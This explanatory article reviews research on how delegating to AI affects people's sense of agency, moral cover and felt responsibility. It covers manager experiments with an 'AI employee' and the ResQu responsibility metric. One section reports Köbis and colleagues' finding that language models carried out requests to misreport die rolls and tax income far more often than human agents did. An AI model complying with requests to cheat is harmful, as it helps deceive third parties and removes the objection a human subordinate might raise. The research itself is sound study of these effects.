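Later experiments have found effects in both directions. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review by Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), lists several that also found a loss of agency under automation and a few that found a gain. In one experiment that found a gain, players moved a dot on a screen in a game made very difficult by a delay in the dot's response. They reported more agency when a computer assistant ignored their incorrect commands and carried out only the correct ones than when the computer obeyed every command.

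The two results are compatible if the effect depends on which part of the job the machine takes. The simulator took over the participant's choice, while the game left the choice with the player and removed the mistakes. An AI agent could do either. An employee who decides what each customer should receive, and has an agent write the emails, may feel more in control than someone who types every message. An employee who tells the agent to "sort out the refunds" has handed over the choice as well.

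Delegating to an AI agent may be more like giving orders to people than like flying a plane. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered somebody else to act than when they acted themselves. People who followed coercive orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they chose freely. Both the commander and the subordinate in a human hierarchy can therefore feel that the act belonged mostly to the other. If the subordinate is an AI agent, the commander is the only person who could feel that the act was theirs.

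### Somebody else could have acted

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others who could help are present. One explanation, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, is that each person feels less responsible because the responsibility seems to be shared. This might be an excuse people make afterwards, or it might affect how they experience the act as it happens.

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, studied voluntary actions whose outcomes varied in how bad they were. Participants felt less agency over an outcome when another player could have acted, even though it was always obvious who had caused it. The other player was a computer, but participants believed it was a person.

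Beyer's follow-up experiment, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (2018), gives a reason to doubt that participants were making excuses. They reported less agency when they lost more points and when they had a co-player, but the co-player's effect did not depend on the size of the loss. If participants had been making excuses, the co-player should have reduced their reported agency most after the largest losses. Beyer's team proposes instead that people who plan an action with someone else present also imagine what that person might do, and that this interferes with their own planning.

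Ciardo and colleagues tested whether a robot has the same effect. Thirty people played a game in which a balloon on a screen inflated towards a pin. Participants could stop the balloon by tapping a cube, but they then lost up to 60 points, and fewer the longer they had waited. If the balloon burst, they lost 80 to 100 points. In half of the rounds, a small robot named Cozmo sat across the screen with its own cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon, the participant lost nothing. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had over the number of points lost.

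When participants stopped the balloon themselves, their ratings averaged 6.50 if they were playing alone and 6.23 if Cozmo could also have acted. They lost slightly fewer points with Cozmo there, so worse results do not explain the lower ratings.

In a second experiment, 30 new participants played with two air pumps instead of a robot. One pump worked properly. The other was supposedly faulty and sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which spared the participant any loss, just as Cozmo's tap did. Ratings were similar, at 5.82 with the good pump and 5.72 with the faulty one. A third experiment, with 26 people in the analysis, compared Cozmo with a human partner and found no significant difference between them. Averaged over both partners, ratings fell from 6.58 when participants played alone to 6.28 when they played with a partner.

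Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less agency when they see the other party as an intentional agent, one that acts on goals. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that a robot's presence matters. The drop in agency was 0.27 points with the robot and 0.10 with the pump, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference. Participants also stopped the balloon earlier when the pump was faulty, so the pump changed how they played. Their opinions of Cozmo, including how humanlike and intelligent it seemed, did not predict their ratings of control.

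It's also unclear whether software without a body would have this effect. Ciardo and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to see an ordinary computer program as an actor because its commands happen in a virtual world and their effects in a physical one. An AI agent that explains its plans in fluent English and then changes a customer's order may seem more like a colleague.

But a robot partner can also add to the feeling of having acted. In *When performing actions with robots*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) found that people could develop a sense of joint agency, a feeling that "we" did it, when the researchers presented the robot as intentional. The type of task may explain the difference from the balloon game. Navare's participants performed actions with the robot, whereas Cozmo might step in so that the participant didn't have to act. Drafting emails with an agent is more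 like Navare's task, while skipping a check because an automated reviewer might catch the mistake is more like the balloon game.

### Watching the result less closely

Beyer and colleagues also recorded their participants' brain activity. About a quarter of a second after people learn how an action turned out, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative signal called the feedback-related negativity, which researchers use to gauge how closely a person monitors outcomes. The signal was weaker when another player could have acted, so participants seem to have processed the result of their own action less thoroughly, even though they knew the action was theirs.

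Participants in Beyer's experiment were less engaged with the outcomes, even though they had as much control as before. For a supervisor, this could be a more serious problem than losing control, since the job is largely to notice when something has gone wrong.

Research on driving suggests the same. Pagliari and colleagues cite a study in which reminders got drivers of partly automated cars to hold the wheel and look at the road, yet some still failed to stop the car from hitting an object ahead. In another study, drivers using cruise control took significantly longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only monitor a system are slow to detect its failures and poor at taking over. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as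 a possible example.

Pagliari and colleagues think a weaker sense of agency may help cause the out-of-the-loop problem. They point to evidence that people pay more attention to events they control and remember them better. But people could also feel less agency because they have stopped paying attention, or automation could cause both by making the job dull. The self-driving survey described in MIT Sloan Management Review is mild evidence against Pagliari and colleagues' view, because drivers' sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to retake control.

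### Delegation as moral cover

The participants in these experiments had little to feel guilty about. A person who wants to act selfishly has a reason to welcome some distance from the act, and economists studied this with human go-betweens before anyone studied it with AI.

Hüholt and Szech (2026) review that work in *Trusting machines with morality*. In 2012 Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed that some people prefer to hand a morally loaded decision to somebody else. Delegation led to more selfish outcomes, and third parties punished the delegator less. Jason Dana and colleagues had earlier introduced the idea of "moral wiggle room", in which people use uncertainty about the consequences of their choices to act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves.

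In a 2025 preprint, *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman added ChatGPT to the dictator game, a standard test of generosity. One participant, the allocator, received $10 and decided how much to give to a recipient, who had no say. Allocators could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% of allocators did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer. A control group followed the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effect of putting any machine between the two people.

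Allocators who involved ChatGPT transferred significantly less money, even though people whom the researchers classed as prosocial, who would normally be expected to give more, were more likely to involve it. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because selfish people were keener to use ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that prosocial people feel guiltier about being selfish, so they gain more from an intermediary that takes away some of the guilt. Allocators who attributed more responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to involve it. That fits the explanation, but people may also have decided to use ChatGPT first and then convinced themselves that it was responsible.

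ChatGPT contributed almost nothing to the transfer except a code. If the effect is real, having something that could plausibly share the blame was enough to make the allocators feel less bad about the decision, even without losing control over it.

Hüholt and Szech tested a moral choice in which participants had no money at stake. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, people chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child, which was the default, and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, one group could delegate the decision to an AI and the other to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

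People delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI, even though surveys usually find that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. Participants also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-justification, in which people who want to be rid of a decision persuade themselves that the AI is good at making it. That is plausible, though having the option may also have prompted some people to think about AI's abilities for the first time.

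Delegating a decision may give people moral cover, but it may also make others less willing to reciprocate. In a lending game reported in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers were less likely to repay a loan when the lender had delegated the decision, and the drop was larger when the lender had delegated to an algorithm. Borrowers explained that the lender had not seemed to put in much effort.

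### What people request, and what the machine does

To be dishonest through a machine, a person has to ask for dishonesty in some form, and the machine has to comply. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied each step separately in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In the first study, 597 people privately rolled a die ten times and earned one US cent for each point reported. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, while honest reports would pay about 35 cents on average. Participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, and the researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

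| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified the number to report for each side of the die | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three datasets: honest, always six, or sometimes too high | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

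Köbis and colleagues had predicted the low honesty in the last two rows. A person who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport without spelling out a lie, as they would by writing the rule "if I roll a 2, report 6". They had not predicted that honesty would fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules. Vagueness can't explain that fall, since the rules were explicit. Perhaps people find it easier to write a dishonest rule in advance than to look at a 2 and type a 6.

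The second study had 801 participants, and those in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the machine. Among those who used it, the pattern of honesty was almost the same. The researchers had expected more people to choose the machine when it offered more deniability, but about half chose it with every method of instruction. This counts somewhat against the idea that people seek out machines as moral cover. Many may delegate for another reason, such as avoiding a dull task, and then cheat more because the machine makes it easy. The researchers also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the idea that delegating makes cheating feel less wrong is still an inference from what people did.

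Participants could also write their instructions in ordinary language, as people do with current AI systems. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of these instructions requested cheating, with no evidence that people requested more cheating from the machine than from the human. A fourth study used a tax return instead of the die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a human, a small but statistically significant difference.

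The machines complied with instructions to cheat fully more often than the human agents did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, although refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models.

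Warnings reduced compliance but usually did not end it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity are much easier to apply across many tasks, but they worked less well.

Delegating to machines could therefore increase dishonesty even if people's requests stayed the same. If 100 managers each tell a clerk to lie to customers, these figures suggest that a majority of the clerks may refuse, whereas most of the models would have complied. The manager also loses a subordinate's objection, which might have been the first sign that the request was wrong.

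### From a single act to a long task

None of these experiments used a true multi-step AI agent.

| Experiment | What the machine or other player did |
|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Up to three stages of one manoeuvre per trial |
| Beyer and colleagues | One possible action per trial, by a supposed human player |
| Ciardo and colleagues | One tap on a cube |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | One transfer, by passing on a code |
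| Hüholt and Szech | One choice between two donations |
| Köbis and colleagues | Ten die-roll reports or one tax declaration |

The effects might be stronger with a real agent. The refund system sent 18,000 messages, and the employee probably chose none of them individually. Hours could pass between an instruction and its worst effect, whereas Berberian's participants had to judge an interval of 2.25 seconds. Intentional binding would therefore be of little use for measuring how the employee felt about the messages. But someone who spends a week configuring an agent, choosing its tools and testing its instructions may feel much more like the author of its actions than someone who watches a single automated turn.

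Two theoretical papers from 2026 argue that psychologists need to look beyond physical actions. *Rethinking personhood and agency* stresses that people can play a central causal role without feeling in control, and suggests that AI systems that behave like actors may further weaken their sense of control. According to *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, research has concentrated on bodily movements and their consequences, but generative AI often influences people earlier, as they form a decision.

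This also allows the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent suggests cancelling a batch of delayed orders, and an employee likes the idea, types the instruction and presses "send". The employee might feel fully in control, and would probably show strong binding between the keypress and the confirmation message, although the decision to cancel came largely from the agent.

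## Do people who work with AI hold themselves less responsible, or more?

Two papers seem to give opposite answers. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that some managers took less responsibility for a document when its supposed author was an "AI employee". *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people took more responsibility for a mistake when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person.

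Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things. Wiles's team mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy's team compared an AI with a human. Both teams asked people to divide responsibility between themselves and others. This is a more deliberate judgment than the sense of agency, which neither team measured.

### An employee called ALEX-3

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows.

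The researchers use "AI employee" to mean an AI agent with a standing role in the organisation, which can include a defined set of tasks, access to data or some authority to act. It often runs on the same software as an agent that one person operates. Their example is a finance agent named Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and requests missing documents, but a human manager has to approve each payment.

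About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. The only thing that varied was the introduction, which the researchers assigned at random:

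- **AI tool** (261 managers): the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- **AI employee** (274 managers): the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI that reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisational chart.
- **Human employee** (278 managers): the drafts came from Alex, a recent hire who also reported to the manager and appeared on the chart.

Afterwards the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership, the AI system and anyone else. They could also ask for another person to review the documents. Almost everyone did so when there was no penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and otherwise lost three.

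Across all 813 managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Managers assigned themselves about 58 points of accountability under this label and 59 under the "AI tool" label. They gave the AI three more points when it was called an employee, a difference that is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Their review scores barely changed, and given the margin of error, an average fall of more than about four points on a 100-point scale is unlikely.

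### How to score a review

The review score is called F1, and it combines two measures. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flagged. A manager could get perfect recall by flagging every line, or perfect precision by flagging one obvious typo, so neither measure is enough by itself. F1 is high only if both are high:

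F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages. If seven of those are real errors, precision is 7/10, or 0.70, recall is 7/20, or 0.35, and F1 is about 0.47. If only six are real errors, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.30 and F1 is 0.40. In this example, a drop of seven points in F1 means one more missed error and one more false alarm.

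### Firms that put agents on the chart

The "AI employee" label had large effects on managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart, and almost none on other managers. The average across both groups does not show this difference.

| Outcome | Firms that list agents: "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label | Other firms: "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
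|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 review score | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Requested a review at a price | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Accountability given to oneself | 51 | −9 | 62 | +1 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 19 | +8 | 12 | +2 |

Wiles and colleagues attribute the difference to how credible the label "AI employee" is to a manager. A manager who has never seen an AI on a staff chart may take it as a figure of speech, while one who works with an AI employee every day may start to treat the draft as somebody else's work. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that a person who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but a person who calls the spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve made it. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers about an AI agent named Kevin, and when something goes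 wrong at that manager's organisation, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

The researchers use "accountability wedge" to mean blame that managers assign to an AI system but that a human or the firm would still have to bear. When a manager blames Alex, the human employee, the firm can retrain Alex, withhold a bonus or move Alex to another job, but it has nobody to discipline when the manager blames ALEX-3, the AI system. Under the "AI employee" label, managers in firms that list agents gave about 27 of their 100 points to the AI system, and those points are the wedge. Another manager whom Wiles's team interviewed accepted that nobody would give an AI a bad performance review, but still concluded that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

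Many of the managers who asked for another reviewer were right to ask, because they had missed most of the errors. The researchers scored whether each manager's decision made sense, given how many errors that manager had caught. In firms that list agents, the "AI employee" label raised the share of sensible decisions by about 17 points. The increase in requests can also be read as managers avoiding responsibility, and Wiles described it to HCAMag as "kicking it down the road". Even when a request was justified, the firm would have to pay a second reviewer because the first had missed errors they could have caught.

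### How far to trust the subgroup

The paper does not report how many managers these larger effects are based on. If 23% of the 813 worked in firms that list agents, as in the survey, there were about 187, or roughly 60 for each label. The review scores are based on even fewer, because 100 of the 813 have no F1 score.

Because the groups were small, chance could explain some of these results. The label's effects on review scores and on requests for help differed between the two kinds of firm at the usual 5% significance level. The shift in accountability, the result that bears most directly on felt responsibility, was significant only at the 10% level.

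It also matters whether the researchers planned this comparison before they saw the data. A team that can split its sample in many ways, such as by firm size, industry or seniority, will probably find a significant effect somewhere by luck. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment on 6 January 2026, three days before it began. (The paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since the university's ethics board cleared it in December 2025.) The public part of the registration lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, preferences about governance, and attitudes to AI, but not perceived accountability or a comparison by organisational chart. Wiles and colleagues write that they registered the assignment of responsibility as an outcome. They call the comparison by chart their primary subgroup analysis,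 but do not write that they registered it. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes either one.

Wiles and colleagues could randomise the label but not the kind of firm. Firms that list agents are larger on average, and their managers are more likely to say that their boss encourages them to use AI. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or firm size produced the same pattern, and none did. They do not report a check for seniority, although 43% of respondents in firms that list agents were middle managers, compared with 30% elsewhere.

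In the check on firm size, the "AI employee" label shifted about six points of accountability from managers to the AI at firms with up to 1,000 employees. Yet it didn't change how well the managers reviewed the documents or how often they asked for help. This is another subgroup result and needs the same caution, but it suggests that a person can feel less responsible for an AI's work without checking it less.

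The introductions also differed in length of service, not just in label. Managers in the "AI tool" group had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably relax about a colleague they have had for six months, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not review Alex's drafts any worse.

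### What the press left out

Most readers will have seen a simpler version of the finding. In a story for MIT Technology Review, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O'Donnell (2026) reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee" and were 44% more likely to escalate it for review. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) both give the same 18% and attribute it to a study of more than 1,200 managers. BCG is the consulting firm whose research institute employs three of the paper's four authors.

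These summaries all omit that the average effect was close to zero and that the large effects came from a minority of managers. More than 1,200 managers answered the survey, but only 813 count in the experiment, of whom perhaps 187 worked at firms that list agents. For managers at firms that don't list agents, the estimated effect on review scores was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. An executive at one of those firms could still read the summaries and expect staff to catch nearly a fifth fewer errors if the company gave its chatbot a job title. Krass and HCAMag both report the limitation.

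Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also leave it out when writing about their own experiment. They add that treating AI as an employee can erode professional identity and trust. The evidence for this in the March 2026 paper is a correlation in the survey, and the experiment found no effect of the label on managers' worries about their jobs.

The paper reports a 16% fall where BCG reports 18%. The 16% is the fall in F1, from 0.44 to about 0.37. BCG does not explain its figure, but it may have used a version of the fall in recall, which was about 19% among the same managers and is closer to what people mean by "errors caught". All the detailed results above come from the March version, which is marked "preliminary" on its first page. HCAMag describes a July 2026 version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, in which the fall is still about 16% and still appears only in firms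 that list agents.

### Sharing blame with an AI teammate

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 people from an online research panel. Participants read a short story about a two-member team that handles loan applications at a bank or other lender. In some versions both members were human, and in others one was an AI system. An internal investigation then found the team responsible for a mistake, without establishing which member had caused it. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two. The scale ran from 0, meaning the human the story focused on had no responsibility, to 100, meaning that person had all of it.

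| Study | Mistake | Human in question | Human's share, AI teammate | Human's share, human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | "Employee 1" | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | "Employee 1" | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
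| 4 | Discriminatory lending | "Jo" | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to about 14 points higher with an AI teammate, an effect Nyilasy and colleagues call **AI-induced human responsibility**. They did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four, and they have published their data and code.

The sliders limit what we can conclude from the result. A participant who thinks that software cannot really be responsible for anything has to move the slider towards the human, because it offers no other option. That participant may not feel any guiltier than they would have next to a human colleague. In Study 1, people with an AI teammate were less inclined to shift responsibility away from themselves than people with a human teammate, but they still assigned themselves slightly less than half of it.

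Participants also disagreed more when the team included an AI. In Study 2's falsification story, answers about two humans clustered near an even split, with a standard deviation of 11 points. With an AI in the team, the average was about 65 and the standard deviation was 23, so a fair number of people could have blamed the AI more than the human.

### Why would the human get more?

The proposed explanation is perceived autonomy, or how free an actor seems to choose its actions. After a mistake, people ask who could have acted differently. They see an AI as working within the instructions, training and limits that humans gave it. The human teammate could have questioned or overruled the AI's output, so the human seems to be the one who had a choice. Two human colleagues seem about equally free, and people split the responsibility between them roughly evenly.

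Study 2 tested this. Participants rated the human as considerably more autonomous relative to an AI teammate than relative to a human one. An AI teammate also raised the human's share of responsibility by about 12 points. In the researchers' own statistical model, perceived autonomy accounted for about five of those points, less than half of the effect.

They also tested two rival explanations and found support for neither. The first was that people whose jobs feel threatened by AI might accept blame to show that they still matter. In Study 3, participants with an AI teammate reported no significantly greater threat to their self-worth, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse an AI because it seems to lack a mind. Participants in Study 4 rated how well the AI could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. They credited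 it with less of a mind than a human, but these ratings did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility.

This evidence favours autonomy less clearly than it appears to. Participants divided autonomy between the two parties on the same kind of slider they had just used to divide responsibility. People tend to answer similar questions in similar ways, and someone who has just blamed the human has a reason to rate the human as autonomous. The ratings of threat and mind used a different scale, which did not ask participants to divide anything. Also, none of the studies tested autonomy against mind. A stronger test would vary the AI's autonomy directly, for example by describing one AI that may approve loans alone and another that may only recommend them, and measure whether the human's share of responsibility changed.

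### Can both findings be right?

For most managers they can, because a tool and a human colleague are very different things to compare an AI with. Wiles's experiment included a human employee, so it allows something close to Nyilasy's comparison. Adding the estimated effect of each label to the average for the "AI tool" group gives the accountability that managers kept for themselves:

| Managers | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
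|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| In firms that do not list agents | 62 | 62 | 56 |
| In firms that list agents | 51 | 42 | 57 |

In firms that do not list agents, managers kept more accountability when the employee was an AI than when it was a human, which is the direction Nyilasy's team found. The evidence is not firm, because in Wiles and colleagues' formal test, which pools the human-employee answers from both kinds of firm, the gap is about four points and not statistically significant. Still, these managers' answers do not contradict Nyilasy's. It would be consistent for people to feel more responsible when they switch from a human assistant to an AI and less responsible when their AI tool gets a job title.

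The bottom row does contradict Nyilasy's result. Managers in firms that list agents kept about 15 points less responsibility with an AI employee than with a human one, so the choice of comparison cannot explain their answers.

Perceived autonomy might reconcile the two results. If people hold the human responsible because the AI seems tightly constrained, they should assign more of the responsibility to an AI with a job title, its own duties and a place on the organization chart. The AI in the loan stories had no such standing. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect could reverse when an AI has broad delegated authority, and they leave open how it would apply to AI agents. This explanation is attractive because it accounts for both results with one mechanism, but it remains a guess because Wiles and colleagues did not measure how autonomous ALEX-3 seemed.

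The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Wiles's managers did some real work, while Nyilasy's participants only imagined having done it. A manager who has just spent 20 minutes correcting drafts knows what they contributed, but someone reading a story has to guess, and may give the answer a decent colleague would give. The managers' situation was still partly artificial, because ALEX-3 did not exist and they would not have to answer to anyone for the documents. They were also dividing accountability for work with no known harm, whereas Nyilasy's participants knew that applicants had suffered discrimination or that the bank had lent people too much. People may find it easier to assign accountability to an AI before anything has gone wrong than to tell an auditor afterwards that the AI was responsible.

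Rank is another possible explanation. ALEX-3 reported to the manager, while the AI at the bank was a teammate. A supervisor has a duty to check a subordinate's work, which should increase the supervisor's share of responsibility, but can also argue that the subordinate was supposed to get it right. Neither study varied rank, so we can't tell from their data which effect is stronger. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same real task, varying both the AI's rank and its label, and asking about responsibility only after revealing a costly error.

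### Giving oneself the benefit of the doubt

People often claim credit for successes and blame failures on others or on circumstances, a habit psychologists call self-serving bias. Nyilasy and colleagues claim that AI-induced human responsibility is strong enough to overcome this bias, even though an AI seems an ideal target for blame because it will not argue back.

Their own fourth study suggests that the bias survived. Some participants judged themselves, and others judged Jo in the same situation. With an AI teammate, the first group gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility, while the second gave Jo 64.1. The difference of about eight points went to the AI. With a human teammate, the gap was about ten points. The two gaps do not differ significantly, so people were about as lenient with themselves whether their teammate was an AI or a human. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Dong and Bocian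 (2024), who also found that people judge themselves and others differently when AI is involved.

Participants in these studies had little to gain from blaming the AI, because the loans were imaginary and their jobs were not at risk. The temptation is probably stronger when real money is at stake, as it was in Tontrup and Sprigman's dictator game. Nyilasy's result is also weak evidence about people who choose a machine partly for protection from blame, since their position differs from that of people whose employer has paired them with one.

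### What professionals expect

In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewer first explained what an AI agent is, then asked about workload, autonomy and responsibility. Participants drew on the AI tools they already used, but their answers about agents were largely predictions.

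Physicians and nurses expected to remain responsible for tasks they handed over to AI. One physician said that after a bad outcome "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" A nurse said that a patient harmed by an AI would come to the staff, not to the AI, and the staff would have to deal with it "even if it wasn't actually us who made the decision."

The physician's remark sounds like felt responsibility, while the nurse's is closer to felt accountability and hints that the decision would not really have been the nurse's own. Both might answer yes to the survey question "Are you responsible?", and their answers would not show this difference.

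Several clinicians thought this responsibility would be tiring. They expected to spend less time on paperwork and more on checking the system's work. One nurse worried about never being fully "done", because an agent would keep running after the shift ended. The physician who could not blame the AI also expected to lose control of the work as the system decided more. Keeping responsibility while losing control could lead people either to check constantly or to give up. One nurse feared that people would give up and stop questioning a system that usually works.

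These accounts are closer to Nyilasy's findings than to the accounts of managers who blamed Kevin or "the technology". Clinicians' professions have strong norms about answering for patients, and few clinicians would admit to a researcher that they blame a machine. Those interviewed had also volunteered. But experience may matter as much as profession. The managers in firms that list agents already worked alongside AI with a formal role, while the clinicians' comments about agents were mostly about systems they had not yet used.

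## How much does the supervisor actually contribute to the outcome?

The clinicians Mache's team interviewed expected to remain responsible for work they no longer controlled. Whether a supervisor has really lost control is partly a question of fact. Besides asking the supervisor, an observer can record what a machine recommends and what finally happens over many cases, then calculate how much difference the human makes.

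*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) defines a score from 0 to 1 for a person's causal responsibility for an outcome. A supervisor who approves everything scores 0. The score can show when a "human in the loop" has no influence, but it does not measure how well a supervisor does the job.

### Measuring what the machine leaves open

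ResQu uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If an office approves nine out of ten refund requests, an observer can usually guess the next decision, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. To calculate entropy, multiply each outcome's probability p by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

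H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Now suppose the observer learns everything the machine did in a case. If the observer can then predict the outcome perfectly, the human added nothing. If this knowledge doesn't help at all, the outcome was entirely up to the human. The ResQu score is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements of the situation, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given" (Douer and Meyer use a slash).

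Often a machine gives one of two recommendations, Y, and a human makes the final choice, X. The score is then [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X), where H measures uncertainty and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both the recommendation and the choice. Two of the team's later papers misprint H(Y) as H(X).

The calculation depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that only the machine and the human affect the action, so if a software fault sometimes changed a decision after the human had made it, the score would count the change as the human's contribution. It also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time and can be estimated from a long enough record of the system. The probabilities change if a supervisor is still learning or tires during a shift. In such cases, Douer and Meyer advise caution with the exact score and suggest testing how much it changes when the inputs change.

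### A worked example

Suppose an AI system recommends approving half of all refund requests and rejecting the other half. An employee makes the final decision and departs from the recommendation at random in 5% of cases. Approvals and rejections are still equally common, so the uncertainty about a final decision is one bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 95% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

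0.05 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits.

Dividing by one bit gives a score of about 0.29. Other rates of departure give these scores:

| Share of recommendations the employee departs from | ResQu score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The score depends on how varied the decisions are as well as how often the employee changes them, so it is not simply the percentage changed. Changing one decision in 20 gives a score of 0.29, but the same rate of random changes would give 0.63 if the system recommended approval in 95% of cases, because there would be less uncertainty to begin with. Scores from two workplaces are therefore hard to compare unless their cases are similar.

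### Influence without care

Suppose the system in this example is right 80% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between approvals and rejections. Ana corrects every error. Ben overrides one recommendation in five at random. Both score 0.72, because an observer who knows only the recommendation is equally uncertain about what each of them will decide. But all of Ana's decisions are correct, while only 68% of Ben's are, compared with 80% for the system alone.

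A low score can be equally misleading. If the system made no errors, an employee who studied every request and rightly agreed each time would score 0, and so would one who approved everything without reading it. An employee who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, because their decisions would be perfectly predictable from the system's recommendations, even though they changed every outcome.

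ResQu therefore measures influence as the part of the variation in outcomes that the machine's behaviour does not explain. It does not measure care or merit, so an employer who rewarded high scores would give people like Ben a reason to interfere.

### Better machines leave less to add

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or as harmless, with a human who can overrule it. They described the human's and the machine's abilities by detection sensitivity, which measures how well a detector can tell targets from harmless objects. A detector with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing, and one with a sensitivity of 3 makes few mistakes. They assumed that the human is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some information the machine lacks.

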